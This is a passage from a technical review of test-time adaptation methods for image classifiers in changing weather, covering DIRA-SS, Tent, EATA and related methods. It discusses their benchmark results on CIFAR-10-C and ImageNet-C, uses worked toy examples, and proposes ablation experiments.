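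The new branch cannot yet predict an angle, so the engineers train it for two epochs (passes over the original training images) with the rest of the network frozen. They then store the network on the vehicle, together with the Fisher information for its weights.

When the domain changes, the vehicle collects up to 100 images and assumes that they are upright. It makes rotated copies, labels each copy with its angle, and retrains the shared layers and the rotation branch together. With $l_r$ for the rotation loss, $x_1,\dots,x_n$ for the rotated copies and $\theta_{s,j}$ for the stored value of weight $j$, the objective is

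$$\min_{\theta_e,\theta_r}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} l_r(x_i;\theta_r,\theta_e)+\lambda\sum_j F_j(\theta_j-\theta_{s,j})^2 .$$

Ghobrial and Eder use a learning rate of 0.00001, a penalty weight $\lambda$ of 1, and ten epochs. With the usual four angles, 100 foggy frames provide 400 labelled examples per epoch. The classification branch does not change, because the rotation loss does not depend on it and the penalty on it is already zero. The vehicle then classifies new frames with the retrained shared layers and the original classification branch.

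TTT requires engineers to train the whole network on both tasks from the start. DIRA-SS can start with a classifier that is already trained, and for ImageNet Ghobrial and Eder used a ResNet-18 from a standard software library. The preparation still needs the original training images, both for the two epochs and for the Fisher information, but it takes far less computation than training a network again.

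### What joint training would have supplied

If TTT's joint training succeeds at both tasks, the gradient of the rotation loss with respect to the shared weights is close to zero on clean images. A larger gradient on foggy images is then due to the fog.

DIRA-SS loses this property. Its rotation branch has to predict the angle from features that the network learned for classifying objects, which may carry little information about orientation. Changing the shared layers would probably lower the rotation loss even on uncorrupted images, so part of every update is unrelated to the corruption.

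In an invented example, a network has one shared weight, $\theta$, which starts at 1, the best value for classifying clean images. The best value for the rotation task on clean images is 1.4. Heavy fog raises both best values by 0.5, and light fog raises both by 0.1. Each task's loss is half the squared distance between $\theta$ and that task's best value, and the penalty is $0.4(\theta-1)^2$. The table shows the result of minimising the rotation loss completely.

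| Condition | Classification loss before | After, no penalty | After, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy fog | 0.125 | 0.080 | 0 |
| Light fog | 0.005 | 0.080 | 0.016 |
| Clear | 0 | 0.080 | 0.025 |

Without the penalty, the weight always ends 0.4 above the best value for classification. This still improves classification in heavy fog but harms it in light fog and clear weather. With the penalty, the weight in heavy fog stops at exactly the best value, 1.5, because the penalty strength happens to suit this fog. The same strength reduces the harm in the other two conditions but doesn't prevent it. A jointly trained network, for which both best values are 1 on clean images, would reach the best value for classification in all three conditions without a penalty.

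So besides limiting overfitting in DIRA-SS, EWC may also offset the part of the rotation gradient that was there before the fog. Engineers could measure how large that part is in a real network by running DIRA-SS on 100 clean images and checking whether clean accuracy falls.

DIRA-SS also updates the rotation branch during adaptation, whereas TTT updates only the shared layers. The network can therefore lower the rotation loss without improving classification, because the branch can learn to predict angles from the features of foggy images while those features stay poor.

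### Results with 100 images

Ghobrial and Eder tested a ResNet-26 on each of the 15 corruptions at severity 5. The table compares DIRA-SS with labelled DIRA on six of them, chosen to show the range, and gives the mean over all 15. The figures are accuracy in per cent, and those for the unadapted network come from Ghobrial and colleagues.

| Corruption | CIFAR-10-C: unadapted | DIRA-SS | DIRA | CIFAR-100-C: unadapted | DIRA-SS | DIRA |
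|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 58.5 | 72.8 | 73.6 | 24.2 | 43.2 | 44.7 |
| Defocus blur | 51.9 | 81.0 | 79.7 | 30.0 | 53.1 | 50.9 |
| Glass blur | 59.6 | 62.2 | 65.8 | 30.9 | 39.3 | 40.4 |
| Fog | 50.0 | 73.9 | 72.6 | 19.6 | 40.9 | 37.9 |
| Contrast | 19.2 | 73.6 | 60.2 | 8.4 | 39.5 | 33.3 |
| JPEG | 79.8 | 77.3 | 79.5 | 50.0 | 49.6 | 51.7 |
| Mean of all 15 | 59.6 | 74.1 | 74.5 | 31.4 | 45.2 | 45.8 |

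On both benchmarks, DIRA-SS scores within a point of the version given every label. Ghobrial and Eder call this impressive, and this comparison is the most important one for a vehicle without labels.

The means are close largely because of one corruption, though. Under reduced contrast, DIRA-SS beats DIRA by 13.4 points on CIFAR-10-C and by 6.2 on CIFAR-100-C. Over the other 14 corruptions, DIRA leads by an average of 1.4 and 1.1 points, respectively. Labels therefore help somewhat more than the overall means suggest. DIRA-SS's large lead under reduced contrast is also odd, since it uses less information. The most likely reason is that the two methods differ in something besides the labels.

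DIRA-SS does slightly worse than no adaptation under JPEG compression, where the unadapted network was already strong. The invented network above shows the same pattern in light fog. New normalisation statistics can also harm a network that is already doing well, so we cannot tell from the drop which mechanism caused it.

Ghobrial and Eder say that accuracy must rise further before systems can rely on continuous adaptation. In heavy fog, the adapted CIFAR-10 network still misclassifies about one image in four.

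### Which layers to share

Before building DIRA-SS, Ghobrial and Eder checked whether a rotation branch could work. The branch can change only the layers it shares with the classifier, so sharing the early layers would achieve little if the classifier adapts to a corruption mainly through its last layers. They adapted a ResNet-18 to different corruptions with labelled DIRA and found that the weights near the input varied most between the adapted networks, as described in the previous section.

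This only loosely supports the design. Variance between adapted networks depends on the size of the weights, so a layer with large weights can vary a lot in absolute terms while changing little in proportion. Variance also measures how much the weights changed, and a layer's weights can change a lot without affecting accuracy. A more direct test would put only the adapted early layers into the source model, then only the adapted late layers, and measure the accuracy of each combination on corrupted images.

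A ResNet consists of four blocks of layers, and Ghobrial and Eder tried sharing the first block, the first two, the first three, or all four. With about five images, sharing two blocks gave the highest accuracy and sharing all four gave the lowest. With more than five images, sharing only the first block gave the lowest accuracy, and the other three choices were about equal. They chose to share two blocks.

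Sharing all four blocks leaves only the output layer outside the rotation task. Adaptation then changes nearly every weight in the network using only five images, and each change alters the features that the frozen output layer depends on. With two blocks shared, the later half of the classifier keeps its source weights. It isn't obvious why the number of shared blocks stops mattering with more images. The early layers may correct most of the corruption, so that the later layers receive nearly normal features and need little adjustment.

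Ghobrial and Eder compared the four options by mean accuracy over the same 15 CIFAR-10-C corruptions that appear in their results, rather than the four extra ones set aside for such trials. This probably had little effect on the 100-image score, because three of the options performed about equally with 100 images, but it may have inflated the scores for five images.

### Five images, a hundred images and a change of corruption

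Most of the experiments used one fixed random draw of images. To see how much the draw matters, Ghobrial and Eder removed the fixed random seeds and repeated the retraining 200 times, with five images and with 100. The figures after the ± sign are standard deviations over the repeats.

| Images | Mean accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, % | Gain over the unadapted network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.6 | – |
| 5 | 68.6 ± 0.7 | 9.0 |
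| 100 | 74.1 ± 0.1 | 14.5 |

Retraining on five images gives more than 60% of the gain from retraining on 100, and the choice of images hardly affects it. This is a valuable result for a vehicle that has just entered fog. However, every repeat started from the same trained network, so the standard deviations measure only the variation between sets of images, not between networks. Random draws from CIFAR-10-C also tend to contain several kinds of object, whereas five consecutive frames from a camera may all show the same lorry.

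Ghobrial and Eder also presented four corruptions one after another, and then all 15. For each of the four, accuracy rose with the number of images and levelled off by 100, sooner for some corruptions than for others. As with DIRA, each retraining starts from the stored network, so the test is episodic.

DIRA-SS does not crop or mirror the images. The stated reason is that this might interfere with the rotation task. A vertical flip certainly could, since an upside-down lorry would be labelled as rotated by 0 degrees. Small crops and left-right mirroring are less of a problem, and Sun and colleagues used both in TTT. With only five images, a few mirrored copies might help, and this would be easy to test.

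### What produces the improvement

Ghobrial and Eder credit the gain to the rotation task and the EWC penalty. Their experiments vary the number and choice of images and the number of shared blocks, but none removes the penalty or the rotation loss, and none tests refreshing only the batch normalisation statistics on the same images.

That last omission matters because, as with DIRA, retraining may update the statistics unintentionally. In PyTorch, the software library used for the DIRA experiments, a normalisation layer in training mode updates its running statistics with each new batch, giving that batch a weight of 10% by default. Freezing the learned weights does not stop these updates unless the engineer also puts the normalisation layers into evaluation mode.

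If the layers stay in training mode, the stored statistics change quickly. Each epoch contains at least one batch, so ten epochs contain at least ten, and the share of the source statistics that remains is at most

$$0.9^{10}\approx0.35 .$$

After 40 batches it is 1.5%. The learning rate has no influence on these numbers.

The weights, by contrast, move very slowly at a learning rate of 0.00001. If the program takes a separate step for each of the four copies of five images, ten epochs make 200 steps. Each small step lowers the rotation loss by about the learning rate times the squared length of the gradient. Over 200 steps, the loss would fall by a barely noticeable 0.02 or so with a gradient of length 3, but by about 0.2 with a gradient of length 10, which could matter. Larger batches would mean fewer steps and even less change. Rotation learning could therefore contribute, but a nine-point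 gain from five images would need steep gradients that also happen to point in a useful direction for classification.

Other results are consistent with this suspicion. On CIFAR-10-C, DUA, which changes only the normalisation statistics, removed 26% of its network's errors with five images and 45% with 100. DIRA-SS removed 22% and 36%. These figures can't be used to rank the methods, because the source models differ and DUA makes many altered copies of each image, but they do show that changing the normalisation statistics alone can produce gains of this size.

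The early levelling-off also suggests that DIRA-SS gains more from new batch statistics than from rotation learning. New statistics bring most of their benefit within a few dozen images, whereas online TTT, which used no batch statistics, was still improving after tens of thousands. More images would mean more gradient steps, so if rotation learning drove the gains, accuracy would probably keep rising past 100 images unless the penalty stopped the weights from changing first.

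Refreshed statistics might explain the odd result for contrast. The contrast corruption pulls every pixel towards the average of its picture, and matching means and variances is well suited to undoing that. DIRA-SS would replace more of the source statistics than DIRA, because it feeds the network four copies of each image instead of one. With batches of 100, for example, ten epochs on 100 images would give DIRA ten batches and leave 35% of the source statistics in place, enough to leave a large shift mostly uncorrected. DIRA-SS would get 40 batches and keep almost none. Replacing more of the statistics would hurt DIRA-SS where the source statistics were nearly right, and JPEG is one of the corruptions on which it trails DIRA. The ImageNet-C results that Ghobrial and colleagues list show a similar pattern under reduced contrast, where replacing all the statistics gives 10.2% and DUA, which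 keeps some of the old ones, reaches 4.1%.

This is a conjecture about the program. The two papers give the optimiser, the learning rate and the number of epochs, but not the mode of the normalisation layers, so the statistics may or may not contribute. Ghobrial and colleagues have published the code for DIRA, where readers can check which call sets the network's mode before retraining and whether a later call freezes the normalisation layers.

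The labelled version also offers some evidence that the penalty helps, because DIRA outperformed plain gradient descent, though mostly with fewer than about ten images. If the same pattern holds here, the penalty should contribute something to the 68.6% that DIRA-SS reaches with five images and little to the 74.1% it reaches with 100.

### An experiment that would decide it

A few extra runs could distinguish between the explanations. Each would start from the same stored network and use the same images, batches and number of epochs as DIRA-SS.

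| Run | What an accuracy near 74% with 100 images would mean |
|---|---|
| Statistics update, weights stay fixed | New statistics are enough, and neither rotation learning nor the penalty is needed |
| Rotation loss and penalty, statistics frozen | Rotation learning under the penalty is enough, as Ghobrial and Eder suppose |
| Rotation loss without penalty, statistics frozen | Rotation learning is enough by itself |
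| Rotation loss without penalty, statistics update | The penalty is not needed |

A run that keeps the penalty but drops the rotation loss does not need its own row. The weights start at their stored values, where the penalty and its gradient are both zero, so they would never change. Any improvement would have to come from the statistics.

More than one run might reach 74%. Rotation learning and updating the statistics could each correct the same shift in the early layers. If so, either would be enough, and updating the statistics would be preferable because it takes less compute.

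The differences should be easy to detect. With 100 images, the standard deviation between draws is 0.1 points, so a few repeats would be enough to detect a gap of half a point. With five images it is 0.7 points, and 200 repeats would reduce the standard error of the mean to about 0.05 points.

A quicker check, which requires no further retraining, is to take the model after DIRA-SS has adapted it and test the adapted weights with the source statistics, then the source weights with the adapted statistics. If the first combination scores about 60% and the second about 74%, the improvement came from the statistics. This check is less conclusive than the full set of runs, because the weights were adapted alongside the new statistics and may depend on them.

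The penalty is worth testing separately, with $\lambda$ set to zero and then to values spread over several powers of ten. As with DIRA, the effect of $\lambda = 1$ depends on how the program computes the Fisher information. The Fisher values may also be poor estimates of each weight's importance, since Liu and Chang (2026) argue that EWC protects some weights needlessly. Replacing them with the same value for every weight, scaled to give the same total penalty, would show whether they help DIRA-SS or whether a uniform penalty works as well.

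### Leaving earlier domains out of account

Ghobrial and Eder choose to ignore accuracy on earlier domains, so they do not report the network's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images after it adapts to fog.

This choice makes sense because the vehicle can reload the stored network when the fog clears, and mistakes made in fog cannot build up through snow and rain. A vehicle in fog has no immediate need for high accuracy in sunshine, and a method that tried to stay accurate in every past domain at once would have to compromise between them.

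But the vehicle must first detect that the fog has cleared. Suppose its detector needs 50 clear frames to do this. At ten frames per second, the vehicle drives for five seconds with a network adapted to fog, whose accuracy on a clear road is unknown. The delay is harmless if clean accuracy falls by one point, but if it falls by 20, the detector's speed becomes a safety requirement. Scoring the adapted network once on the clean test set would measure the drop, with no change to the method.

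Patchy fog is harder to handle because conditions can change faster than the model can retrain. In Ghobrial and Eder's tests, retraining took three to more than six seconds, on top of the time needed to collect images. If the road alternates between fog and clear air every few seconds, the new weights may be ready only after the condition they were meant for has passed. Good accuracy in both conditions would then be more useful than the best possible accuracy in one.

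Restarting from the stored network also discards earlier adaptation, so a vehicle that adapted to fog on Monday has to adapt again when fog returns on Tuesday. Engineers could save the adapted shared layers and their statistics for each kind of weather. Each saved version would be smaller than a full network because only two of the four blocks change. The software would then have to recognise which kind of weather had returned, which is harder than detecting a change.

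## Entropy minimisation and a penalty against forgetting (Tent and EATA)

*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2021) adapts a network by changing only the scale and shift parameters of its normalisation layers. A ResNet-50 has about 53,000 of these, or 0.2% of its parameters, which makes it practical to save an adapted version for each kind of weather. Tent learns from the confidence of the network's own predictions, so it needs no labels, training images or rotation branch and can be applied to almost any pretrained classifier. However, the network's confident predictions may be wrong.

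EATA (Efficient Anti-forgetting Test-time Adaptation) adds two precautions. It skips images likely to mislead the update, and it penalises changes to important parameters in the same way as DIRA. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022) proposed the method in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* and measured accuracy on clean images after adaptation, a test that is missing for TTT and DIRA-SS.

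### One step of Tent

When a batch of $B$ foggy frames arrives, each batch normalisation layer uses that batch's own mean and variance. The network gives every frame $x$ a probability $p(c\mid x)$ for each of $C$ classes. The loss is the average entropy of these predictions, which measures how widely they are spread:

$$L=-\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{c=1}^{C}p(c\mid x_i)\,\log p(c\mid x_i).$$

The software computes the gradient of this loss with respect to the scale and shift parameters, then adjusts them by one small step to reduce the loss. All other weights stay fixed. The network has already classified the batch by then, so the step can only help with later batches.

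Suppose the network assigns a frame probabilities of 0.6 for lorry, 0.3 for car and 0.1 for bus. The entropy of this prediction is about 0.90 nats (using natural logarithms). If the probabilities were 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02, it would be about 0.38 nats. Tent minimises entropy, so it favours the more confident prediction, whether or not the frame shows a lorry.

The derivative of the entropy $H$ with respect to the score of class $c$, before the network turns scores into probabilities, is $-p_c(\log p_c+H)$. If Tent could adjust the three scores directly, a step with a learning rate of 1 would change the probabilities from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.68, 0.24, 0.08). The loss would fall by the same amount whether the frame showed a lorry or a car, but the step would be an improvement only if it showed a lorry. If it showed a car, the correct class would lose a fifth of its probability.

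### How confidence can undo fog or make it worse

Tent helps because all images share the parameters it adjusts. Take an invented network with two classes, and let $m$ be the log-odds of "lorry" over "car", so that the network predicts "lorry" when $m$ is positive. The only adjustable parameter is a shift added to $m$ for every frame. Each frame's entropy changes with $m$ at the rate

$$\frac{dH}{dm}=-m\,p(1-p),$$

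where $p$ is the probability of "lorry". Every frame therefore pulls the shift towards the class it already favours. The pull is strongest when that class has a probability of about 82%, and fades towards zero for frames that are nearly certain or evenly split. The table assumes 50 lorries and 50 cars.

| Condition | Log-odds, lorries | Log-odds, cars | Pull of each lorry | Pull of each car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
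| Light fog, before adaptation | +1.5 | −3.5 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Light fog, after adaptation | +2.5 | −2.5 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Heavy fog, before adaptation | +1.5 | −0.5 | 0.22 | 0.12 |

In clear air the log-odds are +2.5 for lorries and −2.5 for the other class, and light fog lowers them all by 1. The lorries then pull the shift up more strongly than the other images pull it down, so it grows until the pulls balance at 1, which exactly cancels the fog. Tent's gain comes from correcting images such as a less distinct lorry that the fog had pushed into the wrong class, at −0.2, and that the shift raises to +0.8.

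In heavy fog the network classifies all 100 frames correctly, but with low confidence for the cars. The lorries again pull harder. As the shift grows, the network becomes less confident about the cars, and they pull less. Once the shift passes 0.5, the network classifies the cars as lorries too, and they start to pull in the same direction as the lorries. Entropy falls towards zero while accuracy drops from 100% to 50%. A real network has many more classes and parameters, but it can drift towards a few easily recognised classes in the same way.

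### Results on ImageNet-C

Niu and colleagues ran Tent on a ResNet-50 at severity 5, in batches of 64. All figures below are error rates in per cent, and the means cover all 15 corruptions. Unless marked otherwise in the table, the network adapts throughout the 50,000 images of each corruption and resets before the next.

| Method | Mean | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 82.0 | 75.6 | 94.6 |
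| New normalisation statistics | 66.5 | 51.5 | 75.9 |
| Tent, reset after every batch | 69.4 | 53.2 | 83.9 |
| Tent | 57.4 | 42.5 | 74.9 |
| EATA without its penalty | 51.9 | 39.9 | 55.0 |
| EATA | 52.2 | 40.1 | 55.7 |
| EATA, never reset | 52.0 | 40.3 | 55.8 |

More than half of Tent's improvement over the unadapted network comes from the new statistics. The entropy steps lower the error by a further nine points, but only if they accumulate across batches. When Tent was reset after every batch, it did slightly worse than a version that updated only the statistics, although that version used larger batches and blended in some of the source statistics. In the same comparison, TTT had a mean error of 62.4% with a jointly trained network. TTT needed 20 gradient computations per image and Tent needed only one, so Tent was a considerable advance when it appeared.

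A vehicle entering fog won't have 50,000 images. Niu and colleagues also adapted the ResNet-50 to smaller samples under Gaussian noise. Tent reached 13.7% accuracy with 256 images, 20.9% with 10,000 and 28.4% with the full set. New statistics alone give 15.5%, so the entropy steps contribute essentially nothing in the first few hundred images. (The smaller samples contain different images, and accuracy does not rise smoothly with their size.)

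### Mild corruptions and batch size

On CIFAR-10-C the entropy steps contribute less. Guha Majumdar and Saha ran Tent on the same wide ResNet they used for the new-statistics results described earlier. Averaged over all 75 conditions, Tent improved accuracy by 13.3 points over the source model, compared with 12.2 for new statistics alone. Tent's advantage over new statistics alone grew from 0.5 points at severity 1 to 1.9 at severity 5. It was largest under the heaviest impulse noise, where Tent reached 67.0% accuracy, compared with 63.7%.

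They caution that this ranking is not firmly established, because the confidence intervals of the two average gains overlap. But those intervals mainly reflect differences among the 75 conditions. Both methods classified the same images, so a paired comparison of their scores in each condition would be much more sensitive. Tent's higher average at every severity also suggests that its advantage is real, though small.

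Tent did worse than the source model in six of the seven mild conditions where new statistics did harm. In the mildest brightness condition it lost 1.1 points, 0.8 of them from new statistics alone. The source model was already so accurate there that the entropy steps had little to correct. Tent still takes a step on every batch, so a vehicle running it in light haze would use extra computation and get a slightly worse classifier.

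Over six corruptions at severities 3 and 5, new statistics became more accurate as batches grew from 32 to 128 and 512 images, but Tent's average accuracy rose from 83.8% to 85.1% and then fell to 84.8%. Larger batches give better statistics but fewer steps, since 10,000 images make 313 steps in batches of 32 and only 20 in batches of 512. Guha Majumdar and Saha offer this trade-off as a possible explanation and say that confirming it would require varying the number of steps separately.

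### Splitting the entropy in two

Ma, Li and Xiang (2025), in *Decoupled Entropy Minimization*, trace Tent's drift to the form of the loss. With $z_c$ for the score of class $c$, they rewrite the entropy as

$$H=-\sum_c p_c z_c+\log\sum_c e^{z_c}.$$

Minimising the left-hand part raises the scores of classes that are already likely. Minimising the right-hand part limits this effect by lowering every score in proportion to its probability. Because the two parts are coupled, their effects cancel as a prediction approaches certainty, and the most reliable images contribute almost nothing. Ma and colleagues call this reward collapse. In the two-class example, it appears as the shrinking influence of the nearly certain frames. They also found that after Tent had adapted a vision transformer to noisy images from equally common classes, the model's predictions were heavily concentrated on some of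 the classes, which they call easy-class bias.

The proposed remedy, AdaDEM, divides the loss by the size of the left-hand part's gradient, so that confident images count for more. It also replaces the brake with one that uses a running average of the predictions for each class to counteract classes that have become dominant. The table shows mean accuracy on ImageNet-C in per cent.

| Network and test | No adaptation | Tent | AdaDEM |
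|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, reset between corruptions | 31.5 | 40.0 | 44.8 |
| ResNet-50, never reset | 31.5 | 31.2 | 37.7 |
| Vision transformer, reset between corruptions | 38.8 | 53.1 | 61.5 |
| Vision transformer, never reset | 38.8 | 58.6 | 63.2 |

Removing the resets erased Tent's entire gain on the ResNet-50 but raised its accuracy on the vision transformer. Whether carrying changes from one corruption to the next is harmful therefore depends on the network. It also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps. When Ma and colleagues switched the vision transformer from plain gradient descent to Adam, a common alternative, Tent's accuracy without resets fell from 58.6% to 48.5%. AdaDEM reached 64.4% with Adam, and it worked across a range of learning rates about ten times as wide. This helps in a vehicle, which has no labels for tuning the learning rate.

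### Which images EATA learns from

EATA keeps the entropy loss but applies it only to selected images. Niu and colleagues sorted noisy images by entropy, adapted a ResNet-50 to different portions of them and tested it on the whole set. Adapting to low-entropy images helped more than adapting to high-entropy ones, and including the most uncertain images could reduce accuracy. This is probably because uncertain predictions are often wrong, and making them more confident reinforces the mistakes.

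The method multiplies the loss of each image by a weight

$$S(x)=e^{E_0-E(x)}\cdot\mathbb 1[E(x)<E_0]\cdot\mathbb 1[\cos(p(x),m)<\epsilon].$$

Here $E(x)$ is the entropy of the prediction, $p(x)$ is the list of class probabilities, and $\mathbb 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The vector $m$ is a running average of earlier predictions in which each new batch has a weight of 10%. The cosine measures how similar $p(x)$ is to $m$.

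Niu and colleagues set the entropy threshold at $E_0=0.4\ln C$, where $C$ is the number of classes. This gives 0.92 nats for CIFAR-10 and $0.4\times6.91=2.76$ nats for 1,000 classes. A prediction spread evenly over about 16 classes has an entropy of 2.76 nats, so the rule is lenient and a confident mistake passes easily. Among the images that pass in the 1,000-class case, one with an entropy of 0.38 nats has a weight of 10.8, and one with an entropy of 2.70 nats has a weight of 1.1.

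The cosine test is meant to drop images that add nothing new. It compares predictions rather than pixels, so two very different pictures of lorries count as similar. If the running average is even across 1,000 classes, a fully confident prediction has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{1000}=0.032$, which is below the threshold of 0.05, so the image is kept. If one class's share of the average has doubled to 0.2%, a confident prediction of that class has a cosine of 0.063, and the image is dropped. Niu and colleagues present the test as a way to save computation, but it also counteracts the drift towards a few classes.

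The entropy rule brings most of the gain in accuracy. Under the heaviest Gaussian noise, it lowered Tent's error from 71.6% to 65.7% and cut the number of images used for updates from 50,000 to 26,694. Adding the cosine test lowered the error to 65.0% and the images used to 19,121. Run time falls by less, because the software still has to classify every image before choosing which ones to use for updates. One run with this selection took 102 seconds, compared with 113 for Tent.

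All the weights are greater than 1, so EATA also takes larger steps than Tent. To check whether the larger steps explain EATA's advantage, Niu and colleagues raised Tent's learning rate. At ten times the usual rate, Tent's error under the heaviest Gaussian noise rose from 71.6% to 87.1%, so the choice of images must matter.

EATA's selection of images matters most when conditions vary within a batch. Niu and colleagues shuffled all 15 corruptions at severity 5 into a single stream of 750,000 images. The unadapted ResNet-50 scored 18.0%, Tent 2.3% and EATA 26.6%. Selection does not help when images arrive one at a time, because normalisation statistics computed from a single image are unreliable. Tent and EATA both scored 0.1% in that test. When the software kept the latest 32 images and computed the statistics over all of them, Tent reached 28.1%, and EATA's selection without the penalty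 reached 30.8%.

### A setting that switches EATA off

In the CIFAR-10-C study by Guha Majumdar and Saha, EATA performed almost the same as new statistics alone, with an average difference of 0.09 points. They conclude that EATA's filter can leave too few images to learn from, which makes the method effectively inactive.

This probably happened because they used a cosine threshold of 0.05 and a penalty strength of 2,000, which Niu and colleagues chose for ImageNet, instead of the original CIFAR-10 values of 0.4 and 1. If the running average is even across the ten classes, a fully confident prediction has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{10}=0.316$ with it. The filter would keep that image at a threshold of 0.4 but reject it at 0.05, and less confident predictions have even higher cosines. After the initial batch, the filter would reject nearly every image, and the penalty would restrict any remaining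 updates.

So the result is weak evidence of how EATA performs with its intended settings, under which Niu and colleagues measured an average CIFAR-10-C error of 19.7%, compared with 20.2% for Tent and 28.4% without adaptation. But it does show that a threshold suited to 1,000 classes can disable the method on ten, and that the scores would not look wrong, because new statistics still raise accuracy.

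### The penalty on important parameters

The other half of EATA is elastic weight consolidation, whose derivation appears in the section on DIRA. For each image, the network minimises

$$S(x)\,E(x)+\beta\sum_i\omega_i(\theta_i-\theta_{s,i})^2,$$

where $\theta_i$ is a scale or shift parameter, $\theta_{s,i}$ is its source value, and $\omega_i$ is its importance. DIRA computes importance from the training set. EATA needs only a small set of unlabelled source images $x_1,\dots,x_Q$. The source model classifies each of them, and EATA treats its top class $\hat y_q$ as the correct one:

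$$\omega_i=\frac1Q\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\left(\frac{\partial\log p(\hat y_q\mid x_q)}{\partial\theta_i}\bigg|_{\theta=\theta_s}\right)^2 .$$

Niu and colleagues used 2,000 images and found stable results with 300 or more. They set $\beta$ to 2,000 for ImageNet so that the penalty and the entropy loss were similar in size. The need for such a large value is unsurprising because the network classifies most clean images with near certainty and, as with the empirical Fisher described earlier, such images add almost nothing to $\omega_i$.

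How a deployed system would obtain clean images is debatable. Niu and colleagues suggest picking them out as they arrive, using existing methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Press and colleagues point out that the official code instead uses clean images from the ImageNet validation set, which they say contradicts the method's premise that the training distribution is unavailable. For a vehicle this is a minor problem, because the importance values do not depend on the corruption and the manufacturer can compute them before delivery. For a ResNet-50, the penalty requires only 9.8 megabytes of extra memory.

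### Clean accuracy after each corruption

To measure forgetting, Niu and colleagues adapted a ResNet-50 to one ImageNet-C corruption at severity 5 and measured its accuracy on the corrupted images, then on the original clean ImageNet validation images. They did this for all 15 corruptions, once resetting the model before each corruption and once never resetting it. They plotted the clean accuracies, which the table describes in words. The accuracies on corrupted images are means over the 15 corruptions.

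| Test | Method | Accuracy on corrupted images | Accuracy on clean images afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset before each corruption | Tent | 42.6% | Consistently below the source model's |
| Reset before each corruption | EATA | 47.8% | Maintained |
| Never reset | Tent | Falls to 0% after three corruptions | Falls to 0% after three corruptions |
| Never reset | EATA | 48.0% | Very close to the source model's |

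Without resets, Tent forgot the source domain and collapsed. In further tests at severities 1 to 4, its clean accuracy fell more after heavier corruptions and after more steps. For EATA, the order of events hardly mattered, and its accuracy on corrupted images was about the same with and without resets.

The measurement of clean accuracy favours the adapted networks because each method continued to adapt while classifying the clean images. In batches of 64, the 50,000 images allow 782 further steps, so a damaged network has time to recover, and the score averages over the whole recovery. Each batch also supplies its own normalisation statistics, so statistics left over from the corrupted images cause no error. For a vehicle leaving fog, the relevant measure is accuracy on the first clear frames, which could be considerably lower. The result for Tent without resets is more serious because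 the network did not recover even with 782 steps on clean images.

EATA differs from Tent in both its image selection and its penalty, so the main comparison cannot show which difference prevents forgetting. In a smaller experiment that isolates the penalty, Niu and colleagues ran EATA's image selection with and without it under the heaviest Gaussian noise. Accuracy on the noisy images was comparable, but accuracy on clean images was much higher with the penalty. This is good evidence that the penalty reduces source forgetting, at least for this corruption.

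Guha Majumdar and Saha, by contrast, saw no collapse when they ran Tent through 256 batches of changing CIFAR-10-C corruptions without a reset. Its accuracy rose from 74.4% to 76.4% when Gaussian noise returned. The two results are compatible. Tent collapsed on ImageNet-C after three corruptions, or about 2,350 steps, nine times as many as in the CIFAR stream. The network also had to distinguish 1,000 classes instead of ten and started with far lower accuracy, so many more of the predictions it learned from were wrong.

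### What the penalty costs on corrupted images

A penalty that keeps parameters near their source values could also prevent them from adapting. The table gives mean accuracy (%) from several experiments that compare the same method with and without the penalty. One experiment is from *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which extends EATA to a method called EATA-C. The ImageNet-C tests are at severity 5, and the CIFAR-10-C test covers all five severities.

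| Experiment | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Niu and colleagues: ResNet-50, ImageNet-C, with resets | 48.1 | 47.8 |
| Niu and colleagues: ResNet-26, CIFAR-10-C, with resets | 80.6 | 80.3 |
| Ma and colleagues: vision transformer, ImageNet-C, with resets | 65.1 | 62.2 |
| Ma and colleagues: vision transformer, ImageNet-C, never reset | 64.2 | 64.9 |
| Tan and colleagues: EATA-C, vision transformer, ImageNet-C, with resets | 65.3 | 65.9 |

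On the ResNets, the penalty loses 0.3 points, which is very little given that it preserves accuracy on clean images. With the penalty, the vision transformer tested by Ma and colleagues lost 2.9 points when it was reset before each corruption, but gained 0.7 when it was not. This makes sense because a network that is reset loses nothing by drifting far from its source weights, so the penalty only slows its adaptation. Without resets, the penalty keeps what the network learned on noise from hurting its performance on fog.

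The small gain for EATA-C shows that the penalty need not lower accuracy on a vision transformer. Tan and colleagues tested the penalty with six combinations of the method's other parts, and it changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.6 points. The penalty's strength, $\beta$, may explain the larger loss for EATA. Niu and colleagues chose its value for batch-normalised ResNets, and the same value can restrain a network with different importance values much more strongly.

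### Confident predictions on corrupted images

Minimising entropy makes predictions more confident by design, which is a problem for any software that relies on that confidence, for instance to decide when a vehicle should slow down. Tan and colleagues measured the calibration error, the average gap between a network's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. On ImageNet-C at severity 5, a ResNet-50 had a calibration error of 12.6% without adaptation. New normalisation statistics reduced it to 2.7% and Tent reduced it to 8.5%, but EATA raised it to 14.3%.

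Tan and colleagues describe EATA as better calibrated than Tent, citing Gaussian noise, where its calibration error was 10.5% against Tent's 11.7%, but Tent's average error across corruptions was lower. Comparing these averages isn't quite fair to EATA, because it ran through all the corruptions without a reset, while Tent was reset for each one. Gaussian noise came first in the sequence, and EATA's calibration error was higher on every later corruption except brightness (10.4%), so its excess confidence may have built up over time.

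EATA-C addresses this by training a smaller version of the network, which randomly skips some layers, to agree with the full one. It raises confidence only when the two versions predict the same class, and lowers it when they differ. This reduced the ResNet-50's calibration error to 5.7% and raised its accuracy from EATA's 48.4% to 49.5%. On a vision transformer, accuracy rose from 62.6% to 66.7%.

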